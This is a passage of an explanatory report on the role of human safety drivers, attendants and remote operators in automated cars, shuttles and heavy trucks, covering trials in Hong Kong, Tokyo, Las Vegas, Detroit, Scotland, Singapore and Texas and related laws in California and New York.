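The remote operator may also try less hard while a colleague is in the car, as the pairs did in the experiments by Cymek and colleagues, and might pay more attention knowing nobody else is watching. Five months with two operators could therefore make remote operators look either better or worse than they are.

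According to the Hong Kong Transport Department's *TD approves expansion of autonomous vehicles trial in North Lantau*, the department approved the expansion after examining test reports and making several site inspections. It concluded that remote operation had met its requirements for safety, stability, accuracy and smoothness, with "no abnormalities detected so far". The department did not give a pass mark for any of these requirements.

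The government's news service reported in *自動車無人駕駛測試首日運作暢順* (2026) that the first day without an operator on board went largely smoothly, even in rain. The route included roundabouts and junctions where the cars had to give way. But the rain had to be moderate, because the licence prohibits operation during rainstorm warnings.

The department has since treated each new route separately. In August 2026, it licensed four cars, each with an operator on board, to connect two railway stations in Kowloon, according to Xinhua's *Hong Kong issues pilot licence for autonomous vehicle trial* (2026). It expected complex traffic on that route. A second driverless trial began in mid-September in automated car parks at the border crossing for the bridge to Macau and Zhuhai. The department also planned to accept applications for commercial operation before the end of the year, according to *自動車商業化運作年內接受申請*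 (2026).

### Training and working hours

The Chinese ministry wants safety officers to know traffic law, the automated driving system and their routes, and to hold the professional qualification for the service they work in. The company must retrain them when the software changes. Retraining is useful because a safety driver who has learned to expect a particular mistake may be unprepared when an update replaces it with a different one.

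The Chinese Ministry of Transport's guidelines set no minimum training hours and no maximum shift length. The China Road Traffic Safety Association (中国道路交通安全协会), an industry body, has published a more specialised standard on the skills, training and assessment of safety officers, *智能网联汽车运行安全保障人员能力要求与培训考核规范* (2025), which replaced a 2023 version.

In the Islands District Council's *Baidu Autonomous Vehicle Trial Project in North Lantau* (2024), Baidu said its Hong Kong operators would have more than ten years of professional driving experience and at least 100 hours of full-time training. That is far more driving experience than the three years the American consortium asks for. The training would take about two and a half weeks, slightly less than the Tempe driver received and half of what Pennsylvania wanted in 2020 before anyone tested alone.

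Long driving experience probably helps an operator to recognise a dangerous junction, but it may help less with staying alert while the car drives itself. Most Hong Kong drivers will also have gained that experience with the steering wheel on the other side.

Baidu's licence does not set a maximum shift either. It allows the cars on Airport Island to run for 18 hours a day, including from 1 am to 5 am, when an operator with little to do is most likely to become drowsy. The manager in the control room has to check the remote operators for fatigue, but the conditions don't require anyone to check the people in the cars.

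### Did moving the person change the number of incidents?

Neither Beijing nor Hong Kong appears to have published incident rates for each safety officer position, so outsiders can't tell whether moving the officer changed how safe the cars were. Baidu told Hong Kong councillors in 2024 that its systems had covered more than 100 million km in trials without a "major" accident. It did not define "major" or break down the distance by where the safety officer sat.

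Hong Kong's trial record is still short. By July 2026, officials had issued eight licences for 65 vehicles, and trial vehicles had driven more than 240,000 km, according to *香港運輸署批准機場島進行無人駕駛測試* (譚, 2026), a Hong Kong China News Agency report. Baidu gave the same distance for its own cars up to the end of May, so either its cars account for nearly all of the total or one of the two figures is out of date.

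At the rates in Waymo's 2019 results from Phoenix, cars would average about one contact per 240,000 km if nobody stepped in, and about half a contact with safety drivers on board. A trial of that length with no contacts would be unsurprising in either case, so it would be weak evidence that safety drivers prevent crashes.

Getting an answer from the driverless route will take much longer. American drivers in the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's study had a crash worth reporting to the police about once every 400,000 km. As a rule of thumb, driverless cars would need to cover three times that distance, or 1.2 million km, without any such crash before the department could be 95% confident that they crashed less often than those drivers. Three cars averaging 20 km/h through every permitted hour would take about three years to cover that distance.

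Hong Kong also collects useful data on events that are less serious than crashes and happen more often. Every month, Baidu has to report its system failures, takeover requests, near misses, data-link delays and distance driven. It counts takeovers by remote operators separately from takeovers in the car. Pennsylvania collected almost none of this, and California's new rules cover only takeovers that respond to a system failure. If Hong Kong published the monthly reports, outsiders could at least compare near misses per kilometre before and after the operator left the car.

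The Chinese ministry requires a vehicle to keep at least 90 seconds of data from before an accident or a failure of the automated driving system, three times as long as the UK government suggested. The data include video of the interior and any commands from a remote operator, which could help to explain individual crashes. Investigators can use the video to see whether a safety officer was watching the road well before the danger appeared.

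### Is a person without a steering wheel worth a stage?

The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, responded to the Chinese guidelines by calling for a stricter rule. In *China mandates human supervisors in automated vehicles* (2023), the group's vehicle specialist, Frank Mütze, said driverless cars should not use public roads "without a professional backup driver" until they are proven safer.

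It is hard to prove that a car is safe without a backup driver. A good record with a backup driver on board is partly the driver's work, and simulations like Waymo's give only an estimate, so a company eventually has to test the car without the driver.

Moving the employee out of the car in stages is reasonable. With the employee in the front passenger seat, engineers get a stricter test of the software, and someone can still stop the car if it creeps towards a barrier. If that stage goes badly, the authorities can move the employee back to the driver's seat before the company has built a service around cars with no employee on board.

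The argument is weaker for the rear seat. Someone there has a worse view than in the front, still can't steer, and has to get out to move a stuck car. Crash reports involving Tesla's passenger-seat monitors suggest that a stop button has limits even in the front. Moving it to the back makes it less useful, and engineers learn little more about the software. An employee in the back can still help passengers, which is a reason to provide an attendant but doesn't make the rear seat a separate test of whether the car can drive.

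Hong Kong's approach of running fewer cars and carrying no passengers is probably a better safeguard at this point, because it limits the harm even when the remote operator notices nothing. It protects pedestrians less, because each of the three cars still poses the same risk to them. A remote operator who watches a single car is likely to protect pedestrians better than an employee in the back seat, as long as the data link works.

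## Shuttles and buses: attendants on slow vehicles

Attendants on automated shuttles often have no driver's seat, steering wheel or pedals, only a stop button and perhaps a hand-held controller. The shuttles often travel below 20 km/h, which should give an attendant more time to act than a safety driver has in a robotaxi. Investigators have reconstructed two collisions that low speed did not prevent.

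### Las Vegas, 2017: a controller out of reach

On 8 November 2017, a delivery truck reversing into an alley in downtown Las Vegas hit an automated shuttle on its first day of carrying the public. The shuttle, a Navya Arma operated by the transport company Keolis, had seven passengers and an attendant on board. The collision injured nobody. NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada* (2019) describes the collision using the shuttle's data and video.

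The sensors detected the truck at 45 metres, and the shuttle began to slow at 30 metres. Navya had programmed it to stop three metres from any obstacle. The attendant noticed the truck, felt the shuttle slowing and pressed an emergency stop button as a precaution. By then the shuttle was 3.1 metres from the truck and moving at less than 1 mph, so pressing the button made almost no difference.

The truck kept reversing. The attendant waved and struck the window with his palm, and the passengers waved too. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's front tyre hit it. The truck driver had seen the shuttle coming and assumed it would stop a reasonable distance away. He then turned his attention to the parked cars and a pedestrian on his other side.

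The driver of an ordinary car would probably have sounded the horn and, if the road behind was clear, reversed a few metres. The attendant needed the hand-held controller to do either, and it was in a closed storage space at one end of the cabin. He told investigators that he had considered switching to manual mode but had very little time, and that manual mode was not meant for emergencies. Keolis also had a policy that manual mode was not for emergencies. Yet when Keolis applied to import the shuttle, it had told the federal regulator that trained staff would be in a position to take control if needed.

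The NTSB found that the probable cause was that the truck driver reversed into the alley and had an expectation about where the shuttle would stop. It listed the attendant's "not being in a position to take manual control" as a contributing factor. Eleven seconds is plenty of time to press the horn button on a controller already in hand, but probably too little to fetch the controller, activate it, check behind and reverse. After the crash, Keolis told attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip and keep it available.

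### Tokyo, 2021: a collision at a crossing

On 26 August 2021, a Toyota e-Palette bus in the Paralympic athletes' village in Tokyo struck Aramitsu Kitazono, a visually impaired judo competitor, on a pedestrian crossing. His injuries were minor, but he had to miss his event, according to BBC News' *Tokyo 2020*.

Of the two employees on board, one looked after the five passengers and the other, the operator, watched the road. Toyota (2019) had said that the operator would be "prepared to take control if necessary". In automated mode, however, the operator could not steer or accelerate. The controls were a "GO" button and a "SLOW DOWN" button on a touchscreen, and a physical emergency stop button.

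A committee of Japanese engineering, traffic and legal experts investigated the collision. Its report, *自動運転車事故調査報告書* (2023), gives the sequence:

| Seconds before the bus stopped | Bus | Operator | Kitazono |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1 | Almost stationary before the crossing | Presses GO | Walking along the pavement |
| 5 | Accelerating | Looks towards Kitazono | Walking, looking down |
| 4 | Enters the crossing | Looks ahead | Turns towards the crossing |
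| 2.2 | Travelling at about 6 km/h | Presses SLOW DOWN | About to step off the pavement |
| 1.3 | Detects him within 50 cm; ordinary braking begins | Holding the top of the control panel | Approaching the side of the bus |
| 1.0 | Detects him within 30 cm; emergency braking begins | Holding the top of the control panel | Reaching the side of the bus |
| 0.85 after stopping | Stationary | Presses emergency stop | On the ground |

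The bus had been slowing because its sensors had detected someone other than Kitazono beside the crossing. The operator's first press of GO, which confirmed that the crossing was clear, mattered most because it made the software stop treating people on the pavement there as a reason to brake. Toyota had designed it this way so that a guide standing beside a crossing would not hold up a bus indefinitely. As a result, Kitazono did not trigger the automatic brakes until he was within half a metre of the bus.

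The investigating committee concluded that the operator could have predicted Kitazono's movement about four seconds before the bus stopped, and put the delay at roughly 0.8 to 1.2 seconds, allowing for normal reaction time. After the operator pressed SLOW DOWN, the bus took another 0.6 seconds to start losing speed and travelled about a metre in that time. Toyota had also limited how hard the bus could brake, even in an emergency, to keep passengers from falling over, but this put anyone in front of the bus at some added risk.

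Toyota (2021) stated four days after the collision that the operator "also applied the emergency brakes". According to the committee's timeline, the software had started the emergency braking, and the operator pressed the button only after the bus had stopped. Pressing it cut the power before the computer had saved its detailed sensor records, so investigators lost them.

The training programme included about 33 hours of driving and simulator work, 98 hours of online classes and more practice in the village, so lack of training doesn't explain the delay. Operators also weren't generally reluctant to use the emergency stop. They had used it 42 times during the Olympic period, although it took a bus out of service and made the whole fleet pause.

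A better explanation is that several people each relied on someone else. Toyota had asked for traffic signals at the crossing and, when the organisers refused, thought the crossing needed six guides, but it had only two. The guides' security company had taught them that buses had priority, while Toyota and the organisers believed that pedestrians did. One guide was signalling for pedestrians to stop but did not call out to Kitazono, who probably couldn't see the signal. The operator may have expected the guide to stop Kitazono. Electrek cited local media reports that the operator thought Kitazono would notice the bus. The committee could not settle this because it could not interview any of the three.

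### What Toyota changed

The buses resumed on 31 August. Operators now controlled acceleration, braking and stopping by hand, and the buses made a louder warning sound. BBC News reported that each bus carried two safety staff instead of one. The organisers increased the number of guides from six to more than 20 and assigned some only to vehicles and others only to pedestrians.

Manual speed control addressed a weakness because it let operators drive slowly across a crossing instead of having to choose between buttons. The second lookout probably mattered less. The first operator had looked towards Kitazono five seconds before the bus stopped and apparently misjudged what he would do. A colleague who saw the same man and the same guide could easily have made the same mistake. The committee suggested that coming to a complete stop and checking for about five seconds might have prevented the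 collision, and one operator can do that alone.

No one can tell from the later record which change helped, because Toyota made all the changes at once and the buses ran for only five more days.

### Operators who learn a shuttle's faults

Operators who spend more time on a route can learn where the vehicle makes mistakes. *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (Zhong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes a shuttle in Detroit that linked two residential communities with a medical centre early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Over 13 weeks it carried about 1,500 passengers, many of them older or disabled, at no more than 18 km/h. Four operators took turns on board.

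The same faults recurred. When the shuttle lost its precise satellite positioning, it could brake hard without warning. Its laser sensors registered steam from manholes as a solid obstacle, so it sometimes accelerated and braked repeatedly. It could not drive around a parked car. At some junctions it stopped correctly but could not assess the crossing traffic, so the operator had to decide when it should go. Operators learned when to expect these faults and took manual control beforehand.

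Taking over early also carried a risk, because the operator later had to hand control back. For the handover, the shuttle had to be within three metres of its programmed route and within ten degrees of the correct heading. If its positioning had failed and the operator hadn't noticed, it could brake hard or turn sharply. In one case it swerved by nearly 45 degrees and almost threw the operator off the seat.

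The manufacturer refused to release its operating data, so Zhong and colleagues relied on what the operators observed. Their account is good evidence of which faults recurred, but it can't show how often they happened or how many collisions the operators prevented.

Experienced bus drivers in England described a similar process. For *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project*, Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst (2024) interviewed all six safety operators of an automated minibus that ran around a business park near Didcot in 2023 and later to the railway station. The operators had learned, for example, that the minibus braked harshly near the entrance to an old power station, so they often drove that stretch themselves. By the second phase, they were taking over mainly to keep passengers comfortable and avoid delaying traffic.

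They had also become more tolerant of the bus's mistakes. In the early weeks, some took control "for every small reason". Months later, one said that when the bus went up on a kerb at a roundabout, he had not taken control immediately because it usually corrected itself. Waiting may have been the right decision, but the habit would be dangerous if the bus did not correct itself.

Flower and colleagues report no safety incidents or near misses on either route. None of the six operators admitted to difficulty concentrating, but all of them were keen to stay in the project, and the researchers did not measure their reaction times or track where they looked.

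### Crashes under manual control

Taking over early helps only if the person then drives better than the software would have. Iwata (2022), in *近年の自動運転車（LV2）の公道実証実験における事故事例について*, lists 14 collisions in Japanese road trials of automated vehicles between 2015 and 2022. In two of them, a person had already taken control:

- In Tokyo in March 2020, a Navya Arma, the same model as the Las Vegas shuttle, scraped a parked car. It had detected the car, but switching to manual mode had disabled its automatic braking. The operator made an emergency stop too late.
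- In Otsu in August 2020, a bus driver took over during a tight U-turn because he thought that the bus would not get round. He drove very slowly and checked his mirrors for about eight seconds, but misjudged the vehicle's width and hit a fence post with a sensor cover that stuck out from the front.

The Otsu bus also had no working obstacle braking while the driver was intervening. The lesson from Las Vegas was to keep a controller within reach so the attendant can steer and sound the horn, but these two cases show that using it may turn off automatic obstacle braking. A better design would keep that braking on in manual mode and let the attendant deliberately override it for false alarms, such as those caused by steam.

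In about half of the 14 collisions, by contrast, the person on board reacted late or did not step in at all. One involved a bus in Ito that a remote operator was driving, with nobody in the driver's seat. The brake mechanism failed, so the remote command to stop had no effect. An employee on board eventually braked manually, but not before the bus's mirror touched a pedestrian. Iwata attributes the delay to both people being slow to realise that the brakes weren't working. The employee's presence was still valuable, because a remote operator cannot brake when the mechanism that moves the pedal has broken.

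Singapore had a clearer example of a takeover that caused a crash. On 17 January 2026, a shuttle that the transport company ComfortDelGro was testing in Punggol, a residential district, hit a road divider. It had no passengers, and nobody was hurt. The Land Transport Authority found that the safety officer's intervention caused the collision and that the shuttle would not have crashed without it.

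That finding is a counterfactual, like Waymo's replays, but easier to believe because a road divider doesn't react to the vehicle. ComfortDelGro suspended its automated driving during the investigation. The company and the authority reviewed the procedures for switching between automated and manual driving.

### Crews on two public services

Scotland's CAVForth service put two employees on each bus. It ran full-size single-decker buses over the Forth Road Bridge between Fife and the west of Edinburgh, at up to 50 mph. According to ITPro's *Meet the CAVForth project*, a safety driver stayed at the wheel, as UK law required, while a "captain" took tickets, helped people board and answered questions. Both were professional drivers, and they swapped roles to relieve the monotony.

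| | CAVForth, Scotland | Punggol, Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Open to the public | May 2023 to February 2025 | From 1 April 2026 |
| Vehicles | Five full-size buses | Ten five-seaters and one eight-seater at launch |
| Route | 14 miles, including motorway | Loops of about 10 and 12 km |
| Staff | Safety driver and captain | A safety operator on board throughout the trial rides |

Stagecoach, which ran the buses, used the captain to show what a fully automated service would feel like with an employee on board to reassure passengers. The captain was not there because of a legal requirement and did not act as a second lookout. The arrangement still helped safety, because the safety driver never had to turn round to deal with a ticket or a wheelchair, and separate jobs left less opportunity for social loafing.

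The Didcot minibus also had two operators on board, one supervising and the other helping passengers. Most of the six operators eventually felt they could work alone, provided they had frequent breaks and crew changes. The company then let them choose whether to do so.

Singapore started with much smaller vehicles. Invitation-only rides began in Punggol on 12 January 2026 with an operator in every vehicle, and about 740 people had taken one by early March. The first routes, run by the ride-hailing company Grab with vehicles from the Chinese developer WeRide, opened to the public in April. That month, ComfortDelGro received approval for invitation-only rides with trained operators on board.

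All of Grab's vehicles had passed Singapore's "Milestone 1" assessment, but the trial rides evidently still needed an operator. Elsewhere in Singapore, a WeRide minibus at Resorts World Sentosa, a holiday resort, ran with an operator from June 2024 and without one from July 2025. That year of staffed service is a weak guide to how long Punggol will need operators, since a residential district probably has busier and less predictable traffic than a resort.

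CAVForth ended on 14 February 2025, according to Stagecoach's *Ferrytoll to Edinburgh Park with AB1*. The project team blamed low passenger numbers. BBC News' *'World first' driverless bus service to be dropped* gave an estimated cost of £6.1 million, more than two-thirds of it funded by the UK government, but no separate figure for staff. *Blow for autonomous bus plans as Stagecoach pulls out of trials* (Stonham, 2025) reported that Stagecoach then withdrew from all its automated vehicle projects to concentrate on ordinary bus services.

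A crew of two would struggle commercially. The project hoped to cut the cost of fuel, tyres and maintenance by as much as 25%. That saving would cover the second employee's wage only if those costs were at least four times the wage. If, for example, they came to £16 for each hour a bus is on the road and an employee cost £20 an hour (both figures are invented), the project would save at most £4 an hour, a fifth of the second wage.

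### What looking after passengers costs

Sudden stops can injure passengers on slow shuttles without a collision. In Detroit, an emergency stop threw a standing passenger off balance and caused minor injuries, even though the passenger was holding a support ring. An attendant can reduce this risk by asking people to sit and fasten their belts before the shuttle leaves, and can help anyone who falls.

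Other tasks are harder to replace with equipment. The Detroit shuttle had a ramp, but it was too long to use at some stops. Passengers found the shuttle's wheelchair hooks difficult to fasten alone, especially the hooks behind the wheelchair. Older and disabled riders considered the operator essential. Toyota gave its operators about five hours of training in first aid and rescue. Didcot's drivers remembered fights between passengers on their usual London routes. A camera and a voice link can summon help for someone who collapses, but they can't give first aid or break up a fight.

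All of this takes attention from the road. At 18 km/h, a shuttle covers 15 metres while an attendant spends three seconds turning to a passenger. At 50 mph, the CAVForth bus would cover 67 metres in the same time. Poor design made this conflict worse on the Detroit shuttle. Its operator sat on a fold-down seat without a backrest, and the system status screen was above the operator's head, so reading a warning meant looking away from both the road and the passengers.

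On a slow shuttle, one person can do most of both jobs by doing them at different times. The attendant can deploy the ramp, secure wheelchairs and check belts at the stop, and start the shuttle only when everyone is settled. If someone falls ill or a fight begins on the way, the attendant can usually stop first and then help. This works only if the employer accepts delays and the attendant can reach a stop button and controller from anywhere in the cabin.

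That approach doesn't work on a fast bus, because stopping in a motorway lane to help a passenger would create a new danger. A fast bus that still needs a safety driver should also carry a second person if its passengers are likely to need help while it is moving. A commuter service with few such passengers might manage with the safety driver alone, as ordinary buses manage with only a driver.

Automation also saves less money if the attendant stays after the software no longer needs supervision. China's transport ministry requires a driver or safety officer even on a fully automated bus, and CAVForth's organisers said a staff member would always need to be on board. The Las Vegas shuttle carried 32,827 people in 1,515 hours, or about 22 for each hour an attendant worked. A full-size bus, also with one employee, can carry more than that in a single trip. Small shuttles with attendants therefore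 make most sense where passengers need personal help or where a full-size bus would run nearly empty.

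## Heavy trucks and laws that require a person on board

A freight truck has no passengers, so an employee on board has no wheelchairs to secure or riders to reassure. On 1 May 2025, the truck developer Aurora began a regular freight service between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat. Less than three weeks later, it was putting someone back in that seat, according to Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025). Aurora said this person would not drive.

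### What Aurora's observer was for

Aurora's chief executive announced in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (Urmson, 2025) that the "observer", an employee who had been riding in the back of the cab on some trips, would move to the driver's seat. Paccar, which makes Peterbilt trucks, had asked for a person there "because of certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform". Urmson did not name the parts, and wrote that Aurora's testing showed the truck could operate safely without anyone in the seat.

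Paccar declined to comment at the time, according to the trade news site Trucking Dive. Two months later, an analyst raised the matter on Paccar's second-quarter 2025 earnings call. Preston Feight, the chief executive, replied that safety came first and that having a driver in the truck "seems like the smartest idea". He said he would discuss removing the driver once everything was fully validated for production.

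Both explanations can be true. Aurora was confident in its software, but Paccar did not want its unfinished truck on the road with an empty driver's seat. A person can also help when a part fails, as the employee on the bus in Ito did.

But Aurora did not give its observer that job. A spokesperson told Trucking Dive that observers were there to "assist with a timely recovery" after the truck pulled onto the shoulder, for example because of a burst tyre or weather Aurora had not yet validated its trucks for. They had no say in whether it pulled over. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025) reported that the person could intervene if needed. Both accounts may be right, since anyone in the driver's seat can reach the wheel and pedals, whatever their instructions.

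Aurora has used employees in three different roles:

| Role | Seat | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle operator, on development runs | Driver's seat | Supervise the system and take over |
| Observer, from May 2025 | Driver's seat | Help after the truck has stopped |
| Roadside specialist, from July 2026 | Back seat, on some longer routes | Help with breakdowns |

Only the vehicle operator is clearly a safeguard against crashes. The observer has the same controls but no duty to use them. In an emergency, an observer would probably grab the wheel anyway, but may notice the danger late because observers aren't expected to supervise the truck.

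The observer could also take the blame for a crash. A police officer who finds someone behind the wheel may assume they were responsible for the driving. The observer would then be in Elish's "moral crumple zone", despite having even less of a role than the safety driver in Tempe had.

Aurora continued to call these trips driverless. A spokesperson told Trucking Dive (2025) that the company was "running that software as if there's nobody behind the wheel". If no observer ever touched the controls, those miles are as informative about the software as miles with an empty cab. Outsiders would need a record of every time an observer touched the controls to judge whether that is the case.

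### Where the trucks run without one

Aurora solved its problem with Paccar by buying trucks from another manufacturer, International. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported that Aurora planned to use them to haul freight "without a partner-requested observer" in the second quarter of 2026.

Aurora presented the new trucks on 22 July 2026. They started on the Dallas–Houston route, according to Lockridge's *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (2026). By then Aurora's network had ten routes, apparently counting each direction separately, and extended west to Phoenix and south to Laredo. Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026) gives no figure for how often a roadside specialist rides along, but Aurora said these employees do not observe the truck's performance.

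A week later, Aurora had 25 trucks in operation, only "a handful" of them new Internationals, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). It expected to have a couple of hundred trucks by the end of the year. Feight had "no plans to take the driver out", Transport Topics' *Paccar leaves drivers in autonomous trucks for now* (2026) reported. Whether an Aurora truck needed a person in the driver's seat therefore depended partly on who had built it, even on the same motorway.

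Paccar's trucks do run with no one on board on private roads in the oilfields of Texas and New Mexico, using software from Kodiak, another developer. This suggests that Paccar is cautious because of the consequences of a failure on a public road, where a truck can hit someone who never agreed to the risk.

Kodiak also planned to remove the observer from its Dallas–Houston trucks by the end of 2026. In September, it said the trucks were completing the trip without the observer taking control, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). That is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on how many trips Kodiak counted and whether it included any that went badly.

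### California's rules for heavy vehicles

California did not allow tests of automated vehicles over 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) until 28 April 2026, when the state approved rules that also ended disengagement reports. Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits in August. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that Kodiak was already running a handful of trucks, mostly around its Mountain View office.

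A company has to begin with a safety driver. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons*, which explains the original proposal, defines this person much more strictly than Aurora defines its observer. The test driver must:

- be physically in the driver's seat, whether or not the system is driving;
- hold the right class of licence for the vehicle;
- monitor the road and supervise the system;
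- be able to take over immediately.

A test driver needs a commercial licence to operate a tractor-trailer. The DMV also requires companies to train their test drivers, including in defensive driving and the limits of the automated system. An employee following Aurora's instructions for observers would not qualify as a test driver, because a test driver must supervise the system as well as sit in the driver's seat.

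A developer of heavy trucks has to complete 500,000 test miles, ten times the distance required for cars, before it can apply to test without a driver. Ten trucks that each drove 500 miles a day, five days a week, would cover that distance in 20 weeks.

That distance is long enough to reveal common problems, such as trouble with merging or roadworks, but far too short to measure the risk of a fatal crash. About 5,900 people died in American crashes involving large trucks in 2022, according to slides that Aurora (2026) presented to California's transportation commission. Large trucks drive roughly 330 billion miles a year, or about 56 million miles per death. A truck ten times as dangerous as average would probably still complete the 500,000 miles without killing anyone.

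The next stage requires a driverless testing permit. The California DMV proposed that companies name every remote driver and remote assistant, each of whom would need their own permit. A company would have to apply again before it extended the service to new areas, types of road or hours, or raised the trucks' top speed by more than 15 mph. It would also have to report the software version, so the DMV could connect a safety problem to a particular release.

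The DMV also considered what happens when the police close a freeway. Officers may send trucks onto a detour outside the operational design domain. A safety driver would drive the detour, but a truck with nobody on board may have to stop. A stopped tractor-trailer may block the exit for everyone behind it, whereas a robotaxi can often wait at the kerb.

In California, heavy autonomous trucks being tested with a safety driver may not use roads with speed limits of 25 mph or lower unless they are on a direct route between destinations. Pennsylvania's 2018 guidance treated the same roads as safe enough for a crew of one. California's rule makes sense for trucks because they need a lot of room to turn and have large blind spots, and their developers mostly want to drive on freeways.

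The Teamsters union, which had asked Pennsylvania to keep a human operator on board, sued on 5 August to have California's rules repealed. Popa describes the case as procedural. The union argues that the DMV avoided its duty to study and publish the economic effects of driverless trucks, and did not properly weigh the risk to other road users. Testing had gone ahead by mid-August while the case was pending.

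### Bills that would keep a person in the cab

The union had first pushed for Assembly Bill 316, which would have required a human safety operator in any automated vehicle of more than 10,000 pounds on California's public roads. The bill passed the Assembly 69 to 4 and the Senate 36 to 2. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2023, arguing that the DMV already had enough authority to regulate these trucks.

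Both votes were well above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but legislators did not override Newsom's. They passed a similar bill the next year, and he vetoed that too. A third, narrower bill covered only deliveries of commercial goods to homes and businesses.

| Measure | Would it require a person on board? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 316, 2023 | Yes, in heavy vehicles | Vetoed in September 2023 |
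| California AB 2286, 2024 | Yes, in heavy vehicles | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California AB 33, introduced in December 2024 | Yes, for commercial deliveries | Not law when heavy-truck testing became legal in April 2026 |
| California DMV rules, 2026 | Only in the first stage of testing | In force from April 2026; challenged in court in August |
| Federal AMERICA DRIVES Act, introduced in July 2025 | No, and it would override state laws that do | Introduced in the House |
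| Federal ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | No, but it could have blocked state requirements | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1 |

Newsom vetoed the bills because he wanted to leave the DMV to decide whether to require a person on board, so the union is now challenging the DMV's decision in court. A union win would not in itself require a person on board. The court could send the DMV back to do its economic study, after which the DMV might adopt much the same rules.

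The AMERICA DRIVES Act would matter more to truckers outside California. It would let Level 4 and 5 trucks travel between states with nobody on board, even where state law requires an operator. There is a good practical argument for a national rule, because without one, a truck that could legally leave Phoenix with nobody on board might have to pick up an operator at the California border. But a national rule would also remove the chance to compare states that require an operator with states that don't.

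The proposed ban on state AI laws was much broader. The Transport Workers Union's *Transportation Technology Newsletter* warned in 2025 that it would sharply limit states' power over driverless cars. The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill that July.

### Taxis in New York and Boston

New York has not passed a law about safety associates, but its state law requiring drivers to keep at least one hand on the steering wheel rules out cars with nobody in them. In early 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxis in cities outside New York City. She withdrew the proposal on 19 February, after it failed to win enough support in the legislature, according to AutoConnectedCar's *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* (2026). Opponents included unions representing more than 170,000 taxi and ride-hail drivers.

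The withdrawal did not affect Waymo's permits to test with safety drivers in parts of Manhattan and Brooklyn. But those permits do not lead to approval for a driverless service, so Waymo still needed a change in state law to offer one anywhere in New York.

The hand-on-the-wheel law is a poor way to make supervision safer. On Volvo's test track, drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed about as often as those who didn't. A better law would require the person to watch the road and be able to take over, as California's definition of a test driver does.

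Boston city councillors proposed an ordinance in 2025 that would require a human safety operator in every automated vehicle and a city study of the technology's effects. The council had not adopted it by the end of that year. The study would be useful only if it could lead the city to change the requirement. For example, the city could ask companies to report every time an operator took over during tests, and decide in advance what record would justify removing the operator.

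### Stopping distance and cargo

Unions and safety groups point out that trucks are heavy and slow to stop. The federal brake standard allows most loaded tractor-trailers 250 feet, or 76 metres, to stop from 60 mph. A car braking as hard as in the earlier examples would need about 52 metres. If a stalled vehicle comes into view 100 metres ahead, someone at the wheel has 1.8 seconds to react in the car and 0.9 seconds in the truck.

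A mistake in a truck does more damage than one in a car, which is a good reason to demand more of the software before a truck drives alone. But the case for relying on a person is weaker in a truck, because the person has less time to correct a mistake. Swerving is also riskier, because a loaded trailer can roll over or swing into the next lane.

Aurora says its new sensors can detect objects up to a kilometre away, a distance a truck at 60 mph covers in about 37 seconds. At night, that is much further than a driver can see by headlights. The software must also identify what the sensors detect, and Uber's car in Tempe detected Herzberg early enough but misidentified her. Long-range sensors give the software more time to identify objects correctly, but they give a safety driver more time only if a display shows what they have detected.

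The need to check cargo is a better argument for having people along the route than for having one in the driver's seat. Federal rules require truck drivers to check their load within the first 50 miles and regularly after that, unless the trailer is sealed or can't practically be inspected. Someone has to notice a loose strap before a steel coil falls onto the road. A driver can do this at a stop, but so can a depot employee if the truck stops there.

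### Breakdowns

When a truck breaks down on the road, federal rules require the driver to put out warning devices, usually reflective triangles, within ten minutes. Aurora and other companies asked to use flashing beacons on the cab instead, but the federal truck-safety regulator refused in January 2025. The Transport Workers Union had campaigned for that decision. Its president, John Samuelsen, said the ruling was "having its intended effect", and the union suggested that it was slowing the industry down.

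Four months later, Aurora put its observer in the driver's seat and gave that person the job of helping after a stop. The need to put out triangles may have been the reason, but neither Aurora nor Paccar mentioned it, and an employee in the back seat could have done this just as well. In October 2025, the regulator granted Aurora a temporary waiver to use beacons.

Without such a waiver, the cost of following the rule depends on the number of trucks. To reach a breakdown within ten minutes at 60 mph, a field employee has to be within ten miles. Covering the 200 miles between Dallas and Houston would take at least ten employees spaced 20 miles apart, and probably more, because they can't turn around just anywhere on a freeway. Putting someone in each truck was cheaper when Aurora had three on the route, but field employees would be much cheaper with 50 trucks on the road at once.

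One advantage of a beacon over either arrangement is that nobody has to walk along the shoulder of a freeway to set it up. The companies could test on a closed road whether other drivers notice a beacon as early as they notice triangles.

### Fatigue, cost and crash records

Companies argue that software doesn't get tired. Fatigue is a real problem in trucking, but a federal study of serious truck crashes between 2001 and 2003 classified only about 13% of the truck drivers as fatigued. The 5,900 deaths in Aurora's slides therefore don't measure how many deaths automation would prevent. They also include crashes that car drivers caused, and a driverless truck can't always avoid a car that crosses into its lane.

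Fatigue also limits what a safety operator can do. In February 2026, Aurora announced that it had validated a 1,000-mile driverless route from Fort Worth to Phoenix. At an average of 60 mph, the trip takes nearly 17 hours. Federal rules allow a truck driver 11 hours of driving before a 10-hour rest, so a driver working alone would need about 27 hours. If the same limits applied to a safety operator required by law, the truck would have to stop for 10 hours, carry a second operator or change operators on the way.

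A law that permanently required a person on board would still let companies automate the driving, but it would take away most of their financial reason to do so. On Paccar's 2025 call, an analyst said of Aurora that "the whole point of it is to have a driver out". Drivers' pay and benefits make up roughly two-fifths of the cost of running a truck, and a truck that has to stop while its operator rests also earns less.

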